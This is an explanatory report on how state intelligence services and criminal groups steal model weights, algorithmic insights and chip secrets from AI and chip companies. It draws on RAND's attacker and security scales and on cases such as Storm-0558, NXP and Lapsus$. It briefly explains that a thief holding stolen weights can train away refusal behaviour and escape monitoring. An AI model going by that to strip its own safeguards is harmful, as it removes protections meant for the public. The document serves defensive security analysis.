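# The security gap between state intelligence services and AI companies

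## What AI companies have that other states want

The security gap between state intelligence services and AI companies is the difference between the strongest attacker an AI company can stop and the strongest it should expect. AI companies are the private firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They built their defences mainly against criminal groups, which steal for money or notoriety and have no government backing. State attackers, meaning intelligence services and the groups that work for them, break in to serve a government's purposes and can spend far more time and money on a single target.

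Other states want three kinds of secret. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, found in code, documents and people's memories. Chip design secrets are a chip company's confidential circuit designs, engineering documents, firmware (software built into a device) and driver source code (the code for the software through which a computer controls the chip).

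### Model weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and an architecture, which is a fixed scheme for combining those numbers with the text a user types. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The finished numbers are called the weights, and the company stores them as files.

A model's weights contain the product of nearly everything the company spent on it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists what went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023: computation that would take a single graphics processor thousands of years, a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of training data, and a reported $78 million in training costs. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Training runs have grown since, so a thief would probably save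 more today.

A thief who copies the weights skips all of that, but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Four tokens make about three words, so a million words would have cost less than $7. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much smaller and many engineers need to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

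The thief also escapes the safeguards. Ordinary customers reach a model through the company's servers, where the company can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this on the thief's machines. Companies also train their models to decline certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can weaken this safeguard with further training. RAND judges that abusing a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" is "eminently feasible". Weights therefore matter most of the three once a copy is out, because the buyer of a stolen model can use it the same week.

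Once a model's weights leak, the company cannot get them back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, so theft is a concern only for models that a company has chosen to keep closed.

The size of a leading model's weights makes them harder to steal. They take up terabytes, and each terabyte takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or over nine days at a hundredth of that speed. A thief has to choose between a conspicuous transfer and a long one. But the company cannot keep the weights offline, because the servers that run the model for customers use them and have to stay connected.

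### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work to the know-how behind the models. Some of the insights it describes improve training itself. The best known is the transformer, the architecture that today's language models use. Others are applied once a base model exists, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers.

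AI companies' techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing power a company needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer one year behind in technique would need about 2.8 times the computing power for the same result. Leading companies also increased the computing power behind their models about fivefold a year over the same period. Together, the two gains were equivalent to increasing computing power roughly fourteenfold a year. The 2.8 figure is an average across the whole field's discoveries, many of them published, so no single theft would deliver the full gain.

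Insights vary enormously in size, from a company's own training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code and is too long to memorize, to a tuning trick that may take a few sentences to explain. Small insights are often very valuable. Experts whom the RAND team consulted said the central idea of the transformer, which Google researchers published openly in 2017, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a glimpse of someone's screen can be enough to reveal an insight.

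That makes insights much harder to confine than weights. A company can monitor its network for a terabyte leaving, but it has no comparable way to detect an employee revealing an insight over dinner, and the employee may not realise they have done so. Many people could reveal one, because researchers need insights to improve on them, engineers need them to apply them, and managers see them in slides. The same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Outsiders can also infer some insights from how a product behaves, without stealing anything. The evidence for this is expert judgment from a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 specialists rather than a count of actual leaks, though the reasoning about size and access holds without such a count.

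A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Good technique can lower the cost of training, but the resources needed are still considerable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of its V3 model, a small fraction of what leading American models cost, partly because of its own innovations. But that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Techniques applied after training are an exception, since they cost little to use and a small team could apply a stolen one to a model that anyone can download.

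Stolen insights are most useful to a state with its own AI industry, while stolen weights are useful to almost anyone with enough chips to run them. A state that can train its own models may prefer insights, because weights give it only one model, which next year's model will overtake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. The advantage lasts until others discover the same thing, which can take weeks or years. The two kinds of theft overlap, because an expert can work out some of a company's techniques from its weights.

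### Chip design secrets

AI models train and run on specialised processors. Companies such as Nvidia design these processors and mostly leave the manufacturing to foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies. The most important foundry company is TSMC, in Taiwan. Most secrets about chips are therefore held outside the AI companies, although Google designs its own processors. The designer holds the most, while foundries, suppliers of design software and server makers each receive the part they need for their work. A single engineering document is small enough to email, and even the full design files and source code for a modern processor, though bulky, are far easier to move than physical equipment.

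A stolen circuit design is hard to turn into a working chip. Few factories can make the most advanced processors, and a design drawn for one factory's process needs extensive rework before another can use it. For a government trying to build up its own chip industry, the design saves an uncertain amount of time. Firmware and driver code can be useful sooner, because a thief can search them for flaws in the processors that AI companies already run. A theft from a chip company could therefore make it easier to steal model weights later.

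### The encryption warning of December 2026

AI companies can quickly come to hold something that intelligence services want. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, warned about weaknesses in encryption, which scrambles messages, payments and stored files so that only someone with the key can read them. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The NSA called the discoveries, together with the expected arrival of quantum computers, a "significant threat" and urged operators of military and intelligence networks to move faster to stronger standards.

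The same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices qualified the warning in a joint statement, writing that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. This rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few systems, though many readers took it to mean that the risk is neither immediate nor widespread. The agencies described their statement as a current assessment, made in consultation with the companies.

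Outside experts were calmer and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to change over quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Some press accounts went much further than the official statements. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, wrote that US officials had disclosed that the two companies had built software capable of breaking some encryption standards. The joint statement mentions only "discoveries", and the official who spoke to the Wall Street Journal declined to name the companies. That official did say that the warning was not about the highly theoretical findings Anthropic had published a few days earlier. It is still not known how serious the undisclosed weaknesses are.

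A method of breaking encryption would be worth stealing even if it were years from practical use. Intelligence services record encrypted traffic and keep it until they can read it, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA said that adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. New encryption protects only messages sent after the upgrade, not those already recorded. A service that stole the method early and kept the theft secret could also keep reading new messages from organisations that were slow to upgrade.

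Such a discovery fits none of the three kinds of secret exactly, since it tells a thief little about how to build AI. In practice it would resemble an algorithmic insight, and might fit in a single document. If a model did much of the work of finding it, a thief with a copy of the model's weights could use the model to look for the same weakness, or for others that its developer has not found.

### The two ends of the gap

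It is unclear whether a private firm can keep such things from an intelligence service that has made them a priority. RAND noted that discussions of commercial security often leave out such attackers. It also listed severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in their defences, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Failed attacks rarely become public, so the list can't show how often attacks succeed, but it does show that money and expertise don't guarantee security.

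A company can stop more capable attackers by improving its defences, but it should also expect more capable attackers as its secrets become more valuable. The gap can therefore widen in a week even if nobody at the company makes a mistake, and the encryption discoveries may have had that effect. The gap can also differ between secrets at the same company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company might guard its weights against capable state services but protect its insights only to the ordinary standard of its industry.

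RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from amateurs at OC1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at OC5. It also ranks security on a matching scale from SL1 to SL5, where a system at SL3 can probably hold off attackers up to OC3.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account of the story ran in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, could not confirm it. If the report is right, and if the companies should expect attacks from a capable state that has made them a priority, the gap is at least two levels on a five-level scale.

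## How state attackers differ from criminal ones

RAND's scale of operational capacity rates individual operations rather than the groups behind them. Each level sets a rough limit on the people, time and money that attackers can put into one operation, and on anything they already had in place before it began. A skilled group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of strangers is running an OC1 operation, the same level as a hobbyist's. If ten members of that group spend months attacking one company, that operation is OC3.

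RAND defines the five levels as follows. Infrastructure here means the servers, accounts and software that attackers work from.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
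| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, including specialists in recruiting informants and in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
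| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Staff grows tenfold at each step from OC3 to OC5, while the budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a single disgruntled researcher with a valid login but no budget. RAND put them there because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a professional gang.

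The budgets leave out most of what a state has already paid for. A budget of $10 million for 100 people working for a year comes to $100,000 each, which would cover little more than salaries. An intelligence service can work within that sum because it already owns its tools and its network of servers. RAND warns against judging a target's safety by the market price of breaking in, such as the $500,000 it might cost to buy or develop a flaw in the Chrome browser. A state that has paid for the flaw can use it on many targets, so each extra operation costs much less.

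### What each level can do

RAND listed 38 ways of getting closer to a company's model weights and estimated how likely an operation at each level would be to succeed with each one. The estimates are scores from 1 to 5, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. The difference between levels varies by method, as three rows of the table show.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
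| Social engineering (deceiving staff to gain access) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting an existing flaw in machine-learning software | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

States have little advantage over criminals in social engineering. RAND gives an amateur a roughly even chance of success, and a criminal group already gets the highest score. For attacks on machine-learning software, the code that companies use to train and run models, an organised criminal group scores much higher than a lone professional. A routine state operation scores no better than the criminal group, and only a top-priority one does. States have a near-monopoly on getting an agent hired. Criminals get the lowest possible score for it, and top-priority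 state operations get the highest.

Across RAND's whole table, a criminal group (OC3) has a better than 80% chance of succeeding with two of the 38 methods, compared with nine for a routine state operation (OC4) and twenty for a top-priority one (OC5). Nine methods get the lowest score at every level up to OC3 but a higher score at OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text. They include defeating a building's entry controls, reading secrets from the signals that equipment gives off, and armed break-ins.

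RAND counted an attack as successful if it helped the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remained, so these percentages are not the chance of stealing a model. If a theft took four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, all four would work only about 41% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the odds. An attack that works one time in five would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, unless the method targeted a particular defence, in which case it assumed that the defence was present. Attacks on an AI company with better security should therefore have lower odds of success on many rows.

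The scores are expert judgements rather than measured success rates. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, industry experts and senior staff at AI companies. It showed them draft scores, then revised the scores after their comments and after workshops. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical averages.

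The experts agreed less about states than about amateurs and criminals, so the scores are least reliable for states, where an AI company most needs them. Opinions varied widely on recruiting insiders, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers, and most experts were unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Many of the national security specialists said that the public never learns of the vast majority of operations by well-resourced states. If so, counting known cases would underestimate states, but outsiders have no way to check the specialists' claim. The scores for amateurs may be out of date, because *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools have made hacking easier for beginners.

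### What states have that criminals mostly lack

Skilled criminals can find zero-days, which are software flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about, but they are less likely than states to have a stock of them. RAND gives an OC3 criminal group a 60–80% chance of finding and using a zero-day. It puts the chance of having a stock at 20–40% for such a group, 60–80% for a routine state operation and over 80% for a top-priority one. These stock estimates were among those on which the experts disagreed most. A criminal group that depends on one flaw has to start again when the maker fixes it, whereas a state service with a stock can switch to another.

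A state that can't find such flaws itself can buy tools that exploit them. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey describes software that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. The software could take over an iPhone with a message that the owner never had to open. Jeffrey runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, and used to work on security at Anthropic.

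Attackers can get into a well-defended target through its suppliers. RAND gives criminals a 60–80% chance of getting in through the services and equipment that a company buys. It gives states a chance of over 80%, and they have the resources to work through a long chain of firms. Jeffrey gives the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft, which many companies helped design. By his account, Chinese attackers broke into some of the less secure ones, used that access to reach others, and eventually stole many of the plans. The US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft, but doing so depended on the security of all those contractors.

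Criminals can also bribe and blackmail insiders, and RAND gives them the same 60–80% chance of success as a routine state operation. States can go further by training someone, getting them hired and waiting. They can also use records they stole earlier to identify people who might be open to pressure. Jeffrey recounts how Chinese state attackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts.

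Human sources matter even more when the secret is an algorithmic insight, because someone can reveal it in conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern. Amateurs can also exploit a careless remark, but a state can afford to send specialists to conference after conference and piece together what they hear.

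Governments also have legal power over people and firms at home. A criminal who wants a telephone company's traffic has to break in or pay someone, while a government can order the company to hand it over. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, but warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. The same concern applies to a foreign AI company's offices, employees and suppliers in such a country.

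State attackers can also be more patient and are safer from arrest. A criminal group needs income, so it has a reason to quickly sell or ransom what it finds. Intelligence officers draw a salary even in months when their operations produce nothing, and RAND notes that most advanced attackers of this kind go undiscovered for years. Officers who stay in their own country have little to fear from foreign prosecutors. Some criminals also live beyond the reach of their victims' police, but they can't count on their own government's protection in the same way.

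### Microsoft, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board wrote the fullest public account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

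The attackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to create proof of a user's identity. With it, they could create that proof themselves and open a mailbox without the owner's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw in Microsoft's software made the key work on business and government accounts too, so the attackers could open essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide.

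The State Department found the intrusion on 15 June through a detailed log of mailbox access, which it had paid extra for, and an alarm rule it had written itself, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the department investigated and called Microsoft the next day. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, and did not realise until 26 June that the intruders were using its own key. When Microsoft cut them off, they almost immediately sent deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

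Nobody outside the group is known to have worked out how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a secret quantum computer, and was still investigating nine months later. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation, that the key had leaked into a file recording a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not publicly correct the statement until March 2024.

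Microsoft suspects a connection with an earlier break-in but gave the board no specific evidence of one. The same group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a login to its corporate network, and the group used that access between April and August 2021 to look for documents about how Microsoft verifies identities. If the two break-ins are connected, more than three years passed between the group's first foothold and the emails.

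Stealing a master secret of this kind is difficult even for states. RAND estimates the chance of success at 20–40% for a routine state operation and 40–60% for a top-priority one. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA judged the attackers highly sophisticated, and investigators had linked them to the theft of login secrets from the security company RSA in 2011. But Microsoft made their task easier. It had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after the manual process for replacing them contributed to a major outage, and it lacked protections that other cloud companies had. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, so the case is weaker evidence of what a state could do against a careful company.

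### NXP, 2017 to 2020

The break-in at NXP, a large Dutch chip maker, lasted much longer and began in a more ordinary way. A group called Chimera had access to the company's systems from the end of 2017 until the spring of 2020, according to NL Times' *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems*, which summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC. The intruders logged in to employees' accounts by using details leaked from other services, such as LinkedIn or Facebook, and guessing passwords.

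The same group broke into the reservation systems of the airline Transavia, a KLM subsidiary, in September 2019, and the investigation there led to the discovery of the break-in at NXP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. Innovation Origins' *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years long grip on Dutch chip giant* dates the discovery to early 2020 and adds that the group had also attacked seven Taiwanese chip companies. The public learned of the NXP break-in only on 24 November 2023, more than three years after it ended. Dyami (2023), a Dutch security company, wrote that the group had access for nearly three years, but the dates it gives come to about two and a half.

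The intruders, a group known as Chimera, took chip designs and other intellectual property from NXP. NXP confirmed a theft and said it caused no material damage, but how much the group took is not publicly known. A company whose designs are copied still has the originals and can keep selling chips, so the lack of visible damage is weak evidence of what a competitor gained. Press accounts call Chimera Chinese or linked to China, but that doesn't establish who gave it orders.

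The intruders at NXP got in with leaked login details, which took little that only a state could do. RAND estimates that even an amateur has a 40–60% chance of exploiting such details. How long the intruders stayed and what they targeted, including a string of chip companies and an airline's passenger records, look much more like espionage. A company that expected state attackers to use only exotic tools would have been watching for the wrong thing. Microsoft was luckier than NXP, because a customer noticed its intruders after about a month.

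### What holds states back

Even the largest cyber forces have to choose how to use their people and money. The US Department of Defense has about 61,000 military and civilian staff and over 9,500 contractors working on cyberspace operations, according to *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. But those people defend American networks as well as attack foreign ones. MeriTalk reports that the department plans to spend nearly $20.5 billion on cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, up from about $15.1 billion the year before. That budget also has to cover defence and research.

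Publicly known budgets for attack alone are smaller. A US law of July 2025 provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, according to PYMNTS's *Defense Department to Spend $1 Billion on 'Offensive Cyber Operations'*. That would pay for one OC5 operation or a hundred OC4 operations at RAND's maximum budget for each. Secret intelligence budgets probably add a good deal, and few operations would reach the maximum. Still, the comparison shows how much routine spying a state might give up to put all its resources into a single target.

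Few states could consider an OC5 operation. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, which is less than the budget ceiling for one OC5 operation, though such an operation would spread its costs over several years. China probably has far more people to draw on. RAND reports that the FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them could do the hardest work.

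Skilled people are scarce even in well-funded organizations. On a media call published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a speaker said that the US military has too few properly trained cyber specialists and struggles to keep the ones it has. Some leave for the NSA and many for private companies, and those who stay may earn less than equally qualified colleagues in another branch.

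States also risk losing a zero-day each time they use it, because someone may notice the attack, analyse the code and get the flaw fixed. According to Jeffrey, replacing a zero-day can cost millions of dollars, so advanced states have to be selective even though they can break into almost any target. It makes sense for them to try simpler methods first, as Chimera did with leaked passwords, and save their best tools for targets where those fail.

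Catching a state group in one place can expose or hinder its operations elsewhere. Transavia's investigation exposed the operation at NXP. Microsoft believes an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's network forced the group to use simpler servers in 2023, which investigators could identify more easily once they knew of the intrusion. Defenders can therefore make a state's operations harder even when they fail to keep it out.

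### One state at two levels

States such as China and Russia attack different targets with different levels of ability, though people often speak of defending against them as if each had only one. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but that only a handful of operations in the world reach OC5. The same service may treat one company as routine work and another as a national priority. Jeffrey suggests that SL4 might be enough for a company that is "number 400" on China's list. A company at the top of the list would need SL5.

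The two levels differ little in the ordinary ways of breaking in. RAND gives both a more than 80% chance of success at each of deceiving staff, using leaked login details and attacking software that nobody has updated. They differ more when an attack needs long preparation or a willingness to take risks. The chances of getting an agent hired and of getting past a building's entry controls both rise from 40–60% at the lower level to over 80% at the higher. The chances of reaching an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world, and of carrying out a successful armed break-in both rise from 20–40% to 60–80%.

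Confusing the two levels can make a company too pessimistic or too confident. If it assumes that every state operation is OC5, it may decide that defence is hopeless and neglect measures that would stop the routine ones. If it finds a state group in its network and removes it, it may conclude that it can withstand state attacks, when it has only stopped one operation of unknown priority.

It is hard to say which level an AI company should plan for, because outsiders can't see any state's list of priorities. In 2024, Jeffrey expected the leading states to make the top AI companies a high priority. The case for this has grown stronger as models have become more useful to militaries and codebreakers, but AI companies still compete with weapons programmes and foreign governments' communications for a handful of high-priority places. A state might also assign its best people to stealing a new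 model's weights and leave the same company's chip software to a routine team.

A company can't safely wait for proof that it has become a higher-priority target. Jeffrey reports a RAND estimate that the research needed to reach SL5 might take as long as five years, and a government can change its priorities much faster than that. The company might also see no sign of an OC5 operation in its early stages, or see only another well-qualified job applicant.

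## What criminals have taken from chip companies

Criminal break-ins are much easier to study than state ones because a group that has stolen a company's files usually names the company on its website and threatens to publish the files unless the company pays. Since 2022, such groups have claimed thefts from Nvidia, Samsung, AMD and several of their suppliers, which has created a long public record. Most of that record comes from the thieves, who have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

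Chip companies have an incentive to understate a theft because they want to reassure customers and shareholders, and in the first days they may not know what they have lost. Courts and official inquiries are more reliable than either the criminals or the companies, but they take a year or more and cover only a few cases.

### How to grade a case

It helps to check first who, besides the thieves, has confirmed the theft. A company's admission of a loss is strong evidence because it goes against the company's own interest. A reassuring statement is weaker evidence, and its exact wording matters.

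Suppliers hold some of a chip designer's confidential documents, so thieves with genuine Nvidia files may have entered a supplier's network rather than Nvidia's. How the thieves got in and how long they stayed would show how much skill and patience the theft took. These details are the hardest to get because often only the thieves and the victim's investigators know them.

The last kind of evidence is the files themselves. A screenshot of folder names is weak evidence, since anyone can make one from old or borrowed material. Sample files are better because outsiders can examine them. A published archive shows how much the thieves had, but not where they got it.

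The grades below apply to the theft of chip design secrets, including driver code:

- **Confirmed:** the victim, a court or a public authority has confirmed a theft, and there is good evidence that it included chip design secrets.
- **Partly confirmed:** one of them has confirmed a theft, but not that it included such secrets.
- **Claimed:** the account of what was taken comes only from the thieves.

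The long break-in at NXP, whose intruders behaved like spies, is outside this comparison.

### Nvidia, February 2022

Nvidia detected the break-in on 23 February 2022, according to Lrytas' *„Nvidia“ teigia, kad įsilaužėliai pavogė darbuotojų kredencialus ir bendrovės duomenis* (2022), a Lithuanian report based on Reuters and CNN. Early press accounts disagreed about its severity. The Telegraph reported that the attack had "completely compromised" the company's internal systems, while a source told Bloomberg that it was a minor ransomware attack, in which criminals scramble a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Nvidia said only that it was investigating "an incident", according to The Verge's *Nvidia confirms it’s investigating an ‘incident,’ reportedly a cyberattack*. The attack had reportedly knocked out Nvidia's email, but the company sent The Verge its statement from an Nvidia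 email address.

On 26 February a little-known group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. It said it had spent about a week in Nvidia's systems and copied 1 terabyte of data. As proof it posted redacted folder listings, some censored source code and hashed passwords (scrambled versions that an attacker can sometimes reverse). It threatened to publish the rest, possibly in five parts, unless Nvidia paid by the following Friday, according to HotHardware's *Ransomware Group Lapsus Claims NVIDIA Hacked Back After Its Attack*.

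Copying 1 TB in seven days takes an average speed of about 13 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage and a large company might not notice. The claim is therefore possible, but Nvidia has not publicly confirmed how much data the intruders copied or how long they had access.

Within days, Nvidia confirmed the theft. A spokesperson told CNN that the intruder had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information from Nvidia's systems and had begun leaking them online. The company saw no sign of ransomware or of a link to the war in Ukraine, which had begun the day after Nvidia detected the intrusion.

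The group's first release, about 20 GB, apparently contained source code and confidential data from Nvidia's graphics drivers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack*, although nobody had verified the download when that article appeared. An anonymous source also sent the hardware website TechPowerUp a screenshot that seemed to show the code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving video game images, according to Doupě's *Hackerská skupina dle informací ukradla zdrojový kód technologie DLSS od Nvidie*.

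Lapsus$ also leaked Nvidia staff credentials. Gulf News' *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown* (2026) reports that more than 71,000 employee credentials were leaked. But Nvidia employed fewer than 25,000 people at the time, so most of the credentials can't have belonged to current staff. Former employees, contractors and shared accounts would explain the difference. Old credentials are less useful to a thief than working ones, though people reuse passwords.

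### The chip design files

The most serious threat was to release design files for Nvidia's recent and forthcoming chips. Lapsus$ first wanted the company to remove a limit that made its gaming cards slower at mining cryptocurrency, then demanded that it publish its driver code for anyone to use. The group said it would release the files if Nvidia refused.

Those files are not known to have appeared in public. The first release was about 2% of what the group said it had, so it could have been bluffing about much of the rest. In *Ransomware with a difference derestrict your software or else*, the security company Sophos asked why anyone should believe the group's boasts, and thought the answer might never be known.

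The silence also has other possible explanations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) dates the last message that researchers saw on the group's public channel to 30 March 2022. British police had arrested several suspected members that month. The board also found that Lapsus$ rarely followed up its demands for payment and moved quickly from one target to the next. The group may have had the designs and lost interest, or sold them privately. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether one of these explanations is right or the group was bluffing.

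Lapsus$ also complained that Nvidia had hacked it back. By its account, Nvidia required any computer using its staff network connection to be enrolled in a device-management system, then used that system to reach the group's machine and encrypt the stolen data. The group said it had kept a backup. Companies use device-management software to lock or wipe lost laptops, and somebody at Nvidia may have done the same to an unfamiliar machine, though HotHardware speculated that a network administrator was taking revenge. If the story is true, it suggests that the group got in with an employee's login. How it got the login has not been publicly established.

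### The London trial

The Nvidia break-in is unusual because a court has examined it. After a two-month trial, a jury at Southwark Crown Court in London decided on 23 August 2023 that two teenagers had taken part in the group's campaign. Psychiatrists had assessed Arion Kurtaj, who was 18, as unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, according to The Star's *Jury says UK teens were part of the hacking group* (2023). The jury found that he had committed 12 offences and convicted a 17-year-old, whom the press could not name, of fraud, blackmail and impairing the operation of a computer. The findings connected both teenagers to offences against Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023).

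In December 2023 a judge gave Kurtaj a hospital order with no time limit and the younger defendant a youth rehabilitation order. The City of London Police said that the pair had worked from their bedrooms, and that Kurtaj kept hacking after officers had arrested him, seized his devices and released him on bail. The police statement refers to "a computer parts manufacturer" and doesn't name Nvidia.

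The trial gave much better evidence of who was responsible than of what they took. Insurance Journal's *Lapsus$ Hacker Targeted Uber, Revolut, Grand Theft Auto Maker, London Jury Finds* (2023) reported that Kurtaj took around 1 TB from Nvidia. But the jury didn't have to measure the data to reach its findings, and the figure matches what the group itself had claimed eighteen months earlier, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent measurement.

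### How Lapsus$ got into companies

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied the methods of Lapsus$ and similar groups. It found that Lapsus$ was a small, loose group with eight to ten known members in April 2022. Most were in Britain and Brazil, and some were under 18. The board received no evidence that the group worked for a state.

Lapsus$ relied heavily on social engineering. Members studied how a company worked, then impersonated its staff, for example to persuade a help desk to reset a password. They bought stolen logins from criminals who specialise in obtaining them. They took over employees' phone numbers to get past the one-time codes that many companies send by text message. They also advertised for insiders and offered up to $20,000 a week for access to the systems of some phone companies.

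None of the attacks the board studied used a zero-day. When these groups exploited software flaws, the makers had already issued fixes. The groups often got in through suppliers, especially outsourced customer support firms. In January 2022, for example, an intruder broke into a support contractor's computer to reach a technology company's internal tools, aiming to reach that company's customers.

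Some of the attacks failed. Companies with several layers of defence resisted them best, particularly if they used an app or a physical token instead of text-message codes and had alarms for suspicious account activity. Lapsus$ also tried to take over phone accounts associated with the FBI and the Department of Defense, but those accounts had extra protection and the attempts failed.

The review is better evidence about the group's habits than about any one break-in. The board spoke to nearly 40 organisations and individuals, but it could not compel anyone to take part, and some known victims refused. It also did not try to attribute particular attacks to Lapsus$, because the members of these groups overlapped so much. So the review makes it likely that the group entered Nvidia through deception or a bought login, but doesn't prove it.

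### Samsung and AMD

In March 2022, within days of leaking Nvidia's files, Lapsus$ published about 190 GB of Samsung's data, more than nine times the size of its first Nvidia release. Samsung confirmed a breach and said the stolen material included source code for its Galaxy devices. Samsung also makes chips, but it did not say that chip designs were taken. The theft is as well established as Nvidia's, but it is weaker evidence that criminals have obtained chip secrets.

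The evidence of a theft from AMD, an American chip designer, is much weaker. In June 2022 a group called RansomHouse claimed to have about 450 GB of the company's data. AMD said that it knew of the claim and was investigating. Any responsible company would say this whether or not the claim was true, so the statement is little evidence either way.

### Foxconn and Jentech

By 2026 extortionists were also naming companies that build equipment around the chips as victims. In May a group called Nitrogen claimed to have taken 8 TB of data from Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles phones and servers for other companies. It said the files included chip documents belonging to Foxconn's customers. This is plausible, since server makers hold such documents. But the size is a poor guide to the damage, because backups and duplicates can fill terabytes.

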